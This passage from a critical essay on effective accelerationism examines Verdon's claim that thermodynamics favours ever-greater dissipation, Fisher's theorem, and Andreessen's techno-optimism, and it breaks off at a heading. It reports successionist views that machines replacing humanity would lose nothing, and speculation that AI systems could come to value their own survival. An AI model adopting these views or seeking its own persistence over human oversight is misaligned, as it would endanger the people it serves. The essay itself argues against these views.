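England's work builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards, like a film in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process gives to the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

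A billiard ball weighing 0.17 kg and rolling at 2 metres per second has about 0.34 joules of energy. By the time friction stops it, all of that energy has gone into the cloth and the air as heat. At a room temperature of 293 kelvin, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 0.0012 joules per kelvin. For the ball to start rolling again by itself, the atoms of the cloth would have to push it in unison. The odds against this are about e raised to the entropy increase divided by Boltzmann's constant. That exponent is about 8 × 10¹⁹, so the odds are a number with more than thirty billion billion digits.

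Crooks's relation therefore explains why processes that dissipate a lot of energy don't spontaneously reverse. It doesn't show that they happen more often than processes that dissipate less. A billiard ball that starts at 4 metres per second gives off four times as much heat as one that starts at 2, so its motion is vastly harder to reverse, but it doesn't follow that players nearly always hit the ball hard.

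To compare two possible futures, A and B, of the same system, one has to apply the relation to each and divide. In the simplest case, where every route to an outcome gives off the same amount of heat, the result is:

P(A) / P(B) = [R(A) / R(B)] × exp[(ΔS of A − ΔS of B) / k]

R is the probability that the system returns from that outcome to where it began in the same amount of time. Verdon's claim is partly true, because if both outcomes are equally likely to revert, the one that dissipates more is exponentially more probable. If A dissipates 10 units of k more than B, its relative probability is multiplied by about 22,000. But if A is also a million times less likely than B to revert, A ends up about 45 times less probable than B.

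The second case is realistic, since a process that gives off more heat will often be harder to undo. Two outcomes can even be equally likely when one gives off far more heat than the other, if that one is correspondingly harder to reverse.

### The other terms in England's equation

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2016) work out a version for realistic systems, where the same outcome can come about by many routes. The logarithm of P(A)/P(B) is then a sum of four terms, each a difference between outcomes A and B.

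The first reflects matter's ordinary tendency to settle toward thermal equilibrium, as cooling coffee does. The second is the return probability, which depends largely on the barriers between states. Diamond at room temperature would be more stable as graphite, but the barrier between them is so high that diamonds last for billions of years. In general, a system is more likely to reach states that it can easily get to and back from.

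The third term is the average amount of work that the system absorbs and dissipates as heat on its way to the outcome. The fourth term, which is subtracted, measures how much that amount varies from one route to another, so dissipation favors an outcome most when it is reliably high.

The fourth term matters a great deal for e/acc because it exactly cancels the third in a steady state, where a system keeps dissipating energy without changing overall. A machine that repeated the same cycle for a thousand years would turn an enormous amount of free energy into heat without making its condition any more probable. The equation favors dissipation that carries a system into a new state from which it seldom returns, whereas Verdon's principle favors capturing more free energy.

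Perunov and colleagues give an example in which dissipation does decide the outcome. A particle sits in the middle of three states of equal energy, with equal barriers to its left and right. An outside force then makes the left-hand state and the left-hand barrier rise and fall together. The particle usually jumps left when the barrier is low. The left-hand state is also low then, so the jump gives off heat, while a jump to the right gives off none. If the barriers start at twenty times the typical thermal energy, a jump to the left is about 22,000 times more likely than a jump to the right when the left-hand barrier is lowest. The physicists chose the force so that the barrier to jumping back stayed constant, which made the particle equally likely to return from either side.

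They then changed the set-up so that two routes led to the same state, one giving off heat and the other absorbing it. Average dissipation stayed at zero. As they made the force stronger, the two routes differed more and the particle reached that state less often, even though it absorbed no less work on average.

Their other example has two kinds of self-copying particle, with growth rates of 1 and 2. After ten units of time, the faster kind should outnumber the slower by about 22,000 to one. Among outcomes with nearly the same return probability, the most likely are also those that have produced the most entropy. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that one can predict the faster kind will win without thermodynamics, but they want a description that would still work where the winner is not obvious.

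However, such cases are hard to calculate. Finding the return probability requires knowing the rate of every possible change in the system, and the physicists point out that anyone who knew all those rates could simply simulate the whole system. They call the idea that driven systems always move toward greater dissipation "too simple to be true in general".

### A history of dissipation

England later called his idea dissipative adaptation. Matter driven by an outside source of energy changes shape at random, and some shapes absorb more of that energy than others. The extra energy can carry the system over a barrier that it would otherwise rarely cross. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry the system back. These changes accumulate, and the system may come to look designed for its surroundings. England has presented this as a physicist's way of understanding what life is, for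 instance in a podcast interview with a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

The 2014 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, made a stronger claim than the published paper. The physicists considered themselves "justified in saying" that a driven system progresses to states better adapted to the drive. By 2016 they expected only that the system's final arrangement would be informatively related to the moments in its past when it had absorbed a lot of work. The published version also describes a wine glass that vibrates in resonance with a singer's voice until it shatters. The glass absorbed a great deal of energy before it broke, but the shards absorb very little. Past dissipation has produced something worse at capturing energy, the reverse of what Verdon expects.

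Verdon is not alone in reading the theory more strongly. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the tiny motors inside cells, concludes that "systems are more likely to follow trajectories that have higher dissipation". The sentence omits the condition that the outcomes be equally accessible, so a reader could easily take it as a universal law.

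The 2016 paper warns against confusing its result with the principle of maximum entropy production, the proposal that systems far from equilibrium settle into whatever state produces entropy fastest. Verdon's claim resembles that principle more than it resembles England's equation. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) acknowledges that physicists have formulated the principle in conflicting ways. It also discusses a model in which many small conducting chains carry a current, and each burns out if too much power passes through it. In this model, the system keeps evolving even after it reaches maximum entropy production.

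### What the tests have found

In one of the clearest experiments, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon put 40 metal beads in oil beneath a high-voltage electrode. From a random start, the beads tended to gather into branching chains, through which the current dissipated energy faster. In another experiment, which Perunov and colleagues cite, silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours into clusters that came to resonate with the light that had shone on them. In a simulation, England's group drove a mixture of particles at a chosen frequency, and the mixture also came to resonate at that frequency.

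Two more simulation studies appeared in 2017, one by Horowitz and England and one by Kachman and colleagues. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) counts both as support, because the simulated systems organized themselves into states that depended on their history of dissipation. *Evolutionary origin of the bipartite architecture of dissipative cellular networks* (2024) credits England's group with showing that such systems move toward rare, highly dissipative states.

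This is good evidence that dissipative adaptation happens. But in each experiment, a simple, steady drive acted on parts that could easily rearrange themselves, and their arrangement determined how much energy they absorbed. For example, the beads could lower the electrical resistance by forming a chain. None of the experiments tests whether the same tendency dominates in systems with many different drives and barriers, let alone in a market economy.

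Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, regard dissipative adaptation as demonstrated in classical systems but unsettled in quantum ones. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a quantum system with three energy levels, in which the most likely final state was the one whose history absorbed the most work. Goettems and colleagues note that in three-level models of this kind the probability rises in proportion to the work absorbed, not exponentially. "Exponentially favors" is therefore too strong even for some of the simple models that support England. Goettems and colleagues studied a particle that can tunnel between two wells while losing energy to its surroundings. They found that the probability of crossing depended on only one part of the work, and that the energy that only shifted the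 wells up and down did not drive the crossing.

Verdon also writes that it is "more optimal" to have more entities that turn free energy into entropy faster. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested a related assumption, that biological processes work better the more they dissipate. They modeled kinesin, a motor protein that carries cargo around the cell using ATP as fuel. As they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but the motor was most efficient at about 3.5 millimolar. They also simulated a chemical clock, which was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In both cases, performance depended on how readily each step could happen as well as on how much energy the system dissipated.

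### The price of a new bacterium

Verdon thinks dissipative adaptation explains why life replicates and why the universe favours matter that is good at replicating. England had earlier used the same reasoning about reversal in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (preprint 2012, journal publication 2013) to calculate the least heat that something must give off to copy itself. The minimum is higher if the copy forms quickly, lasts a long time before falling apart, or requires more order to build.

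He applied this to *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, by estimating how unlikely a new cell would be to turn back into the food it came from. As a stand-in, he used the chance that all of its roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which hold proteins together, would break within one 20-minute division. He concluded that a dividing bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. He also found that a short piece of self-copying RNA works quite close to its limit. The same reaction with DNA, which is far more durable, would need more energy than its fuel provides.

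Even if these estimates are right, the fact that copying must dissipate a minimum amount of energy does not cause copying to happen. A car must burn a certain amount of fuel to climb a hill, but that requirement does not make cars climb hills. England's comparison of RNA with DNA also shows that physics can put the more durable replicator at a disadvantage, because it has to dissipate more energy to grow at the same rate.

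The estimates have since come into doubt. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that bacteria die in more ordinary ways than by having all their peptide bonds break, and that they do so about five times in 10,000 generations. With that death rate, England's formula gives a minimum energy for producing a new bacterium that is less than the energy in a single molecule of ATP. Bacteria actually use more than 40 billion times this minimum, so the formula puts no useful limit on how fast they grow.

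Kolchinsky also argues that the formula's usual interpretation conflicts with thermodynamics, because it assumes that each replicator has both a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its ingredients. If an existing molecule helps to assemble a copy, it must also help to take one apart, so the rate of reversal depends on how many other replicators are present. Real replicators usually break down into waste by a separate process, and no universal law connects the rate of that process with the entropy that copying produces. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory that England used, including the relation between irreversibility and entropy, and disputes only this application.

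### The Earth with and without life

Verdon's principle is about whole civilizations, so the Earth is a fairer test than a bacterium. The Earth is a driven system because sunlight keeps supplying free energy and the planet sends heat into space. Averaged over its surface and over day and night, it absorbs about 240 watts per square metre and emits the same amount as infrared radiation, at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Dividing the emitted power by this temperature gives an entropy outflow of about 0.94 watts per square metre per kelvin. Sunlight brings in about 0.04, since it comes from a much hotter source, so the Earth produces entropy at a rate of roughly 0.9 in the same units.

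The calculation leaves out life because life hardly affects the result. Bare rock warms in sunlight and radiates the heat. A plant stores a little of the sunlight's energy as sugar, which an animal may eat, but nearly all of that energy eventually becomes heat too. A living Earth and a dead one that absorbed the same amount of sunlight would produce entropy at almost the same rate, so the dissipation term gives almost no reason to expect one more than the other. If physics does favour a living planet, the reason must be in the chemistry, which determines what can form from what and how easily it reverts.

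This estimate ignores life's effect on how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Forests, for instance, absorb more sunlight than sand because they are darker. But black paint would dissipate more sunlight than forests do. A completely black, lifeless Earth would absorb about 340 watts per square metre and produce nearly 30 per cent more entropy than the Earth does now.

A defender of e/acc could reply that life and technology also release energy that would otherwise stay stored. Microbes near hot springs on the sea floor live on chemicals that would react only slowly without them, and humans burn coal and split uranium. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) builds a general theory of evolution on this observation. It treats cells, multicellular organisms, societies and technological societies as successive levels of organization, each arising through cooperation among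 systems at the level below and drawing on new sources of energy.

This is a plausible description of what has happened so far. Human energy use is still small, at about 0.04 watts per square metre, or a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That could change if a civilization spread through the solar system, as Verdon hopes. But past increases in dissipation do not establish a law that guarantees further ones, and even this paper includes reservations about whether there will be a level beyond technological society. A civilization that can reach new sources of energy can also destroy itself first, and starting again may then be very hard.

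### A universe with nothing outside it

Verdon attributes the preference for more dissipation to the universe as a whole. England's equation applies to a system that receives work from outside and gives off heat to surroundings at a steady temperature. Jarzynski (2011) reviews the family of results that includes Crooks's relation and states similar conditions. The system begins in equilibrium, and something drives it by changing its mechanical settings. The universe has no known outside, so nothing can drive it or absorb its heat. The ordinary second law still applies, but it implies only that entropy will tend to rise, with or without any civilization.

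Verdon could apply the equation to planets instead of the universe, since stars do drive planets by supplying them with energy. He would then have to work out the barriers and return probabilities for each planet, a step his sweeping conclusion depends on skipping. If he did that work, he might find that most planets stay dead.

Life is also not an especially good way to produce entropy on the largest scale. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than a billion billion times the Sun's entropy. If the future with the most entropy were always the most likely, matter should end up in black holes rather than in computers. In practice, much of it stays out of black holes for a very long time because it is in stable orbits, so the outcome again depends on which physical routes are available.

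### Fisher's theorem and free markets

The physics is meant to show where civilization is going. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses biology to argue that free markets will get civilization there better than planners will. Verdon cites the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. As Verdon puts it, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within the population. He infers that regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

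Fisher's theorem makes the narrower claim that natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on to their offspring. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so mean fitness can still fall if harmful mutations or a worsening environment lower it by more than selection raises it.

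For example, suppose that half of a population grows by 2 per cent a year and half by 4 per cent, and that offspring always inherit their parents' growth rate. The mean growth rate is 3 per cent. Each half is one percentage point from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, and selection raises the mean by 0.01 percentage points a year. If everyone grew by exactly 3 per cent, selection could not change the mean, so Verdon is right to that extent.

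Reducing variety doesn't always slow improvement. If someone removed the slower half, the variance would fall to zero, but the mean would jump to 4 per cent at once. Selection alone would need about 230 years to bring the faster kind to 99 per cent of the population. A regulator who bans a dangerous product does something similar, but has to know which product is dangerous. Verdon argues separately that officials rely on crude models and incomplete information. That is often true, and it is a better argument for markets than Fisher's theorem, but whether it applies has to be settled case by case.

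Applying the theorem to companies also requires a counterpart to inheritance, because variation that successors cannot inherit doesn't speed up selection. Companies do copy one another, but they may copy the wrong thing, or the success may come from a location or a patent that no other company can have.

Fitness in this theorem means success in leaving descendants, not intelligence, happiness or the amount of free energy a creature captures. Tapeworms lost their guts as they evolved, because a worm that lives in another animal's intestine can absorb food through its skin. Selection can also favour changes that leave everyone worse off. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so its descendants spread. Once all the trees are tall, the forest catches little more sunlight than before, and every tree has to maintain a long trunk. Rival companies can likewise spend more on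 advertising every year without selling more.

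## How effective accelerationism gets from physics to values

Suppose that Verdon is right about the physics, and the universe does favour civilizations that capture more energy and become more intelligent. Several more steps separate that claim from the conclusion that machines could replace humans without loss. Most of them appear in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, scattered among remarks about markets and regulation. Put in order, the argument is:

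1. The laws of physics make larger and more intelligent civilizations more likely.
2. People should help to bring about the futures that physics favours.
3. Intelligence does not have to be biological, and the nonbiological kind can spread further.
4. Nothing about a civilization matters except how intelligent it is and how much it grows.
5. Therefore, if nonhuman minds replaced humans and grew at least as well, nothing of value would be lost.

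Verdon writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which he means the thermodynamic bias toward greater and smarter civilizations. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he puts this in religious terms, telling people building humanlike AI that his own side is building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". He also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". He counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, because he thinks consciousness and intelligence can spread to the stars only by moving to other hardware.

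The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is missing from the notes. Someone can welcome the growth of intelligence, believe machines are capable of it, and still think the end of humanity would be a catastrophe, just as a mother can want her daughter to do well at school without thinking a better student could take her place. Verdon came closest to stating the premise in a 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, where he called having more intelligence in a civilization "the ultimate good".

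### Geocentrism, forks and zombies

Verdon supports his indifference to biology with three arguments. He calls it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism, which stays anchored to the human form, as the only moral path. He predicts that people will one day see such views as they now see geocentrism. On Manifold he added that accusing e/acc of caring too little about humans is like yelling at Galileo.

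The comparison has some merit. Astronomers once gave the Earth a special position partly because they lived on it, and people may be giving carbon-based minds a special position for the same reason. If a machine could suffer as a person does, running on silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering. But that is a reason to care about machines as well as humans, not to care any less about humans.

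Geocentrism was also a claim that observation could refute. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, which could not happen if it moved as Ptolemy had described. Observations like this could not show that human lives matter less than people had thought. Someone who learns that the Earth goes round the Sun has as much reason as before to feed her family.

Verdon next argues that if every species among our ancestors had feared evolutionary forks from itself, human intelligence and civilization would never have emerged. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that all change in the species is bad. But both branches of a fork can survive, as the human and chimpanzee lineages have since they split several million years ago. His argument therefore supports letting new kinds of mind develop beside humans, but not letting them replace humanity.

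Even when one kind of creature has replaced another, the benefit to the successors doesn't show that those they replaced should have welcomed the change. An asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and left room for mammals to spread. People can be glad that happened and still want astronomers to watch for other asteroids that might hit Earth.

The remaining argument is about consciousness. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that acts as if it were conscious but feels nothing. If zombies inherited the universe, it might be full of brilliant machines that couldn't enjoy anything, which many successionists would also consider a disaster. Verdon is not worried, because he thinks zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. He assumes that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

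This can't be true of zombies in the strict sense, which behave exactly like conscious beings and so would compete just as well. Verdon must mean systems that are less capable because they lack consciousness. Biology gives him some support, since the cleverest animals seem to be conscious and natural selection doesn't usually preserve a trait that uses resources and does nothing. But consciousness might be a side effect of how brains work, or useful only to creatures built like animals, just as birds flap their wings to fly but airliners fly faster without flapping. If consciousness uses energy and a machine could do the same work without it, competition would favour machines without it.

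By 2026 Verdon himself was saying that serious debate about machine consciousness was only just beginning. If the question is open, competition is a dangerous way to settle it, because the winners might feel nothing and no conscious beings might remain.

### From what happens to what should happen

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. The is-ought gap is the point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. "This mushroom is poisonous" does not imply "You ought not to eat it" without the further premise that you ought not to poison yourself. People rarely state that premise because nearly everyone accepts it.

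Verdon's additional premise is that people should promote what physics favours. He is free to add it, because every moral theory starts from some value that it doesn't derive from facts. This includes hedonic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only good and suffering the only evil, which Verdon considers popular among effective altruists. The is-ought gap therefore refutes the claim that e/acc gets its values from physics while its rivals rely on human prejudice, but it doesn't refute e/acc itself. Verdon's premise is a value judgment, like theirs, and he has to defend it.

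The step from physics to values is hard to defend. If physicists discovered that the universe tends towards dead planets, hardly anyone in e/acc would start campaigning for them. They would presumably still want life to spread, and would regard physics as an obstacle. This suggests that they value life and intelligence for their own sake, and welcome the "will of the universe" only because it seems to lead to the same outcome.

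A better version of e/acc would leave out the derivation and hold that conscious, intelligent life is rare and precious, so there should be more of it and it should last. Verdon says on Manifold that this state of matter is extremely rare and precious. Many people would agree, including many who fear AI. But they would want to know whether humans are part of what is precious, and the answer can't be derived from thermodynamics.

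### Verdon's reply about the values that survive

Verdon answered the is-ought objection in a Twitter thread, writing that one can derive what ought to be from the equations of thermodynamics because what ought to be is what is probable. He admitted that he was deliberately confusing two meanings of "ought". "The bus ought to be here by six" is a prediction, but "You ought to keep your promise" is a moral judgment, and breaking the promise does not prove the judgment wrong.

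Verdon's serious argument was that the two meanings converge over time. People get their values from their culture, and cultures compete. The cultures that survive will be those whose values help their members grow in number and power. He concluded that, in the long run, people will hold values that favour growth. Land had likewise traced everything of value to selection.

This prediction may be roughly right, although it is easy to exaggerate, since values can also spread by persuasion or survive because they do little harm. But it is about which values will win, and, as Negarestani objected to Land, values can win without being justified. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, were pacifists, gave women authority alongside men, and practised celibacy. Few are left, mainly because they had no children, so their decline doesn't show that they were wrong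 about women.

Verdon's own reactions fit badly with his reply. If survival decided which values were right, a tyranny that outlasted every free society would have the right values. When Hsu asked him on Manifold which future he most wants to avoid, Verdon described a world government with a single powerful AI that manufactures the public's consent and controls everyone. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen", he said. He predicted that such a society would stagnate until an asteroid destroyed it, which would be an objection on grounds of survival. But he also said "it's no way to live", and that objection would hold even if the regime could deflect asteroids and lasted a billion years.

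### Resisting a tendency

Talk of the universe's will also suggests that opposing it is futile. Food in a warm kitchen tends to warm up, but a refrigerator keeps it cold without breaking any law of physics, because it adds more entropy to the room than it removes from the food. People who slowed the development of AI, or kept humans in charge of it, would not break the second law either. A statistical tendency describes what usually happens under certain conditions, which people can often change.

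Verdon wavers on whether people can slow or stop progress. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that he didn't think slowing down was an option, and in 2026 he said that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress". Yet he fears that people worried about AI will stifle progress, and says he created e/acc as a counterweight because things would probably have gone badly without one. On the podcast he explained this with the word "hyperstition", meaning a belief that helps to make itself true. He thinks pessimism makes a bad future more likely and optimism a good one.

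That may be partly true, since people rarely found companies they expect to fail. But if beliefs can change the outcome, the outcome is not inevitable, and people need some other reason to choose the future Verdon prefers. Optimism is also not always safer, because pilots who rehearse engine failures are less likely to crash.

Verdon also argues that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that doubles every day is about a thousand times larger after ten days. He concludes that the laws of physics are the only reliable guide. He could point out that forecasters who can't predict the weather on a given day in July still know that July will be warmer than January. But his principle predicts only that growth will happen, not which kinds of beings will grow. If the details are too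 chaotic for anyone to forecast doom, they are also too chaotic to justify his confidence that conscious minds will win.

Even an inevitable outcome need not be good. Everyone dies, but people still have reason to prefer dying at ninety to dying at thirty. If succession were certain, it would still matter a great deal whether it came in ten years or ten thousand, and whether by violence or by choice. Verdon partly accepts this, since he says people can at least avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way.

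He also makes a more practical argument with his slogan "accelerate or die", which is that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that does not. He expects that if the United States and China agreed to a pause, they would secretly carry on. This is a serious argument against a pause by one side, but it depends on espionage, verification and trust, where diplomatic experience is more useful than thermodynamics. It also appeals to the listener's wish to survive, so people who accelerate to keep humans from being left behind have no reason to be content if acceleration leaves them behind anyway.

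### The doctor who sides with the ecosystem

A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* parodied it with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that she die. He spends the appointment explaining how the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things. The commenter asks whether her child should find this persuasive.

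A defender can answer that e/acc recommends expanding life and civilization, not letting nature take its course, and that a living patient can contribute more to that expansion than her nutrients can. This answers the original example, but it means the woman gets her treatment because she is useful. She might instead be eighty-five and retired, and the hospital might be able to sell the electricity for her treatment to a data centre that would make better use of it. If growth is all that matters, the doctor should then turn her away. Most people would take this as evidence that other things matter too.

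### Turning the dial all the way up

Many people who want an objective basis for value pick a quantity from physics or computer science. Such quantities often correlate with things people care about, but not when maximized. A gas, for example, has the most entropy when it has spread into a featureless cloud. Negentropy, which measures how far something is from that disordered state, has the same problem, because a perfect crystal close to absolute zero has almost no entropy and nothing happens in it.

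Complexity is no better as a measure of value. One common definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million letters picked at random need about 4.7 million bits, because no program can do much better than listing them. A novel of the same length needs perhaps one or two million bits, because English is full of patterns. If complexity measured value, the random letters would be worth more than the novel.

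Verdon recognizes the problem in other people's theories. On Manifold he objects that maximizing pleasure leads to slot machines, drugs and virtual reality. He regards pleasure and pain as unreliable signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and proposes to maximize survival directly. The link to survival may explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that pain isn't bad. A patient who knows she will survive a root canal still has an excellent reason to want the anaesthetic.

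His own measure is the amount of free energy that a civilization captures, which he tracks with the Kardashev scale. In the version that the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed, a civilization's rating is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the power it uses in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, for a rating of about 0.73. A civilization that captured the Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would rate about 2.06. It would get this rating whether it used the energy to support trillions of happy people or to run machines that repeated the same calculation forever. A household that replaced its LED bulbs with old-fashioned ones would be making progress by this standard, because it would use several times as much electricity for the same light.

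Verdon accounts for waste by multiplying the energy a civilization uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This is an improvement, but physics has no unit of intelligence, so he has given up the objective measure that was supposed to set his theory apart. His formula also doesn't specify what the intelligence is for, so a brilliant machine that cared only about paperclips could score as well as a civilization of artists and scientists.

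Verdon also speaks of maximizing how long civilization lasts, as if that were the same as maximizing the energy it captures. But some bacteria survive long famines as spores that use almost no energy. If a civilization had enough fuel for a thousand years at its present rate, and its consumption grew by 2 per cent a year, the fuel would run out after about 154 years. Growth might help it find more fuel in time, as Verdon expects, but its survival would then depend on finding it.

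A more modest defender could say that energy use doesn't need to be maximized. More electricity does make poor countries healthier and freer, so energy use is a reasonable indicator of progress over much of its range. But in that case health and freedom are what matter, and people should stop following the indicator when using more energy no longer improves them, as would likely happen if humanity were replaced.

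### Whether Verdon wants humans to persist

Critics often treat the line about the biological substrate as proof that e/acc would let humanity die. The movement usually answers that this won't happen. Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) records a September 2023 debate between its host, Liron Shapira, and a group that included Verdon and his co-founder Bayeslord. Shapira, who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, says his opponents believe that superintelligence is unlikely to disempower people, because new technology has always been worth accelerating.

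*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy. Its followers expect markets to keep AI aligned with humanity, since killing everyone would destroy so much value. The post also reports that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But AI could still kill everyone even if the resulting world would be worth less. His argument also gives humans no special protection, since a world of conscious machines might contain more consciousness than a world of people.

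In 2026, Hsu asked Verdon more directly what he would say to people who feel that nothing could compensate them if humans went away. Verdon said he understood the feeling, which he attributed to evolution, but urged people to take a wider view. He said morality should be "substrate-agnostic", and that people should think about aligning human culture with the persistence of machines as well as machines with human will.

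He then described several routes into the future. Humans could stay as they are, in which case he expects them to become less and less fit and die out. They could change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines. There would also be purely synthetic minds with no connection to humans. He expects all of this to happen and is "at peace with all these paths".

Verdon denies that he hopes for humanity's end. In the same interview he says he wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He points out that present AI systems have little interest in their own survival, and worries that people who threaten to destroy machines could provoke a conflict if that changes. He also admires the human brain for running on only 20 watts, and thinks biology has far more potential than anyone has explored. He advises people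 who believe in the biological substrate to accelerate it too, for instance by engineering humans who could live comfortably on Mars.

These statements make him a successionist in the broad sense, since he accepts a future in which posthumans replace people as they are now, but not in Critch's strict sense, because he doesn't predict imminent extinction. He accepts this future partly because he thinks nobody can prevent it. Persuading him otherwise might change his mind about what to do, but probably not his view that what a mind is made of is morally irrelevant.

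Other supporters needn't share his position. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, and reports that Verdon describes e/acc as a framework others can adapt. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a variant called d/acc. In April 2026, he and Verdon debated in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) whether people can or should steer AI progress.

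Some accelerationists are less guarded than Verdon. In Doom Debates' *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), an accelerationist who posts as lumpenspace puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent, and is fine with it. In the founding notes, Verdon objects to keeping humanity in its current state, but he never says whether it would matter if humanity disappeared.

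## Techno-optimist manifestos and the promise that machines serve people

Marc Andreessen is clearer than Verdon about humanity, and wants there to be many more people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls people "the ultimate resource", a phrase from the economist Julian Simon. He thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion, and he lists depopulation among his enemies. He has not retracted any of this, and in January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 podcast episode about the text.

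A successionist could still use most of the manifesto. Andreessen borrows from people who did not expect machines to keep serving humans, and his reasons for expecting that they will are weaker than he makes them sound.

### What Andreessen borrows

Andreessen takes his central image from Land, writing that technology and markets combine into what Land called "the techno-capital machine". In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, entrepreneurs invent new things to sell them, and competition then lowers the prices of those things too. This resembles Land's feedback between commerce and industry, except that Andreessen thinks the process benefits people, while Land sees humanity as only its temporary host.

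Andreessen takes the pairing of intelligence and energy from e/acc. He wants to put the two in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". But he leaves out e/acc's thermodynamic argument and values energy because it gives people light, safety and warmth.

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. Verdon and Bayeslord appear first, under their pseudonyms, only because the list is alphabetical and their Twitter names begin with an @ sign. Land is on the list, but so are Adam Smith, Andy Warhol, the socialist Bertrand Russell, and Ayn Rand's fictional John Galt. The list shows whom Andreessen admires, but he can't agree with all of them, because their views conflict.

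Another saint is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Futurism, an artistic movement that celebrated speed, machines and war. Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909) calls for poetry to violently attack the forces of the unknown and make them "bow before man". Andreessen repeats the passage with "Technology" in place of "Poetry" and attributes it only to "a manifesto of a different time and place".

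The line puts humans on top, but Marinetti also wanted to be replaced. He hoped that when he and his friends turned forty, younger men would throw them away like useless manuscripts, and he imagined these successors coming to kill them. Those successors were human, but two years later, in a passage that Humanities Underground (2012) quotes, he described an "inhuman and mechanical type". His aim had shifted from using machines to strengthen man to making man more like a machine.

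Andreessen doesn't go that far. *Superhuman Fantasies* (Low, 2026) calls his manifesto "superhumanist" because it treats people as capable of becoming superhuman if a nihilistic establishment stopped holding them back. One section is called "Becoming Technological Supermen", but it recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork, which would train good engineers rather than create a new species.

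### Growth without a stopping point

Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". Read literally, this means growth causes good things, such as medicine and warm houses. But he also writes that "growth is progress", which comes close to calling growth good in itself. The difference would matter a great deal only if growth stopped making people better off.

He also never says how much would be enough. For example, he wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts. A thousand times that for each of 8.2 billion people is about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 60 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of this energy would end up as heat. The planet would have to become roughly 30 degrees hotter to radiate it away, and most people could not live in those conditions, although many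 machines could work in them.

On Earth, there is a level beyond which using more energy is incompatible with keeping people comfortable, and Andreessen does not say which should take priority. He could answer, perhaps correctly, that people will have settled other planets by then and can use the energy there, but the conflict on Earth would remain.

A successionist could also use Andreessen's view of restraint. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. This assumes that delay saves nobody. If a year's delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, more than the about 60 million that AI could save in that year by preventing every death. Andreessen presumably thinks the danger is far too small for this to apply, but he gives no estimate and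 only includes "existential risk" in a list of names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization.

### Dropping one premise

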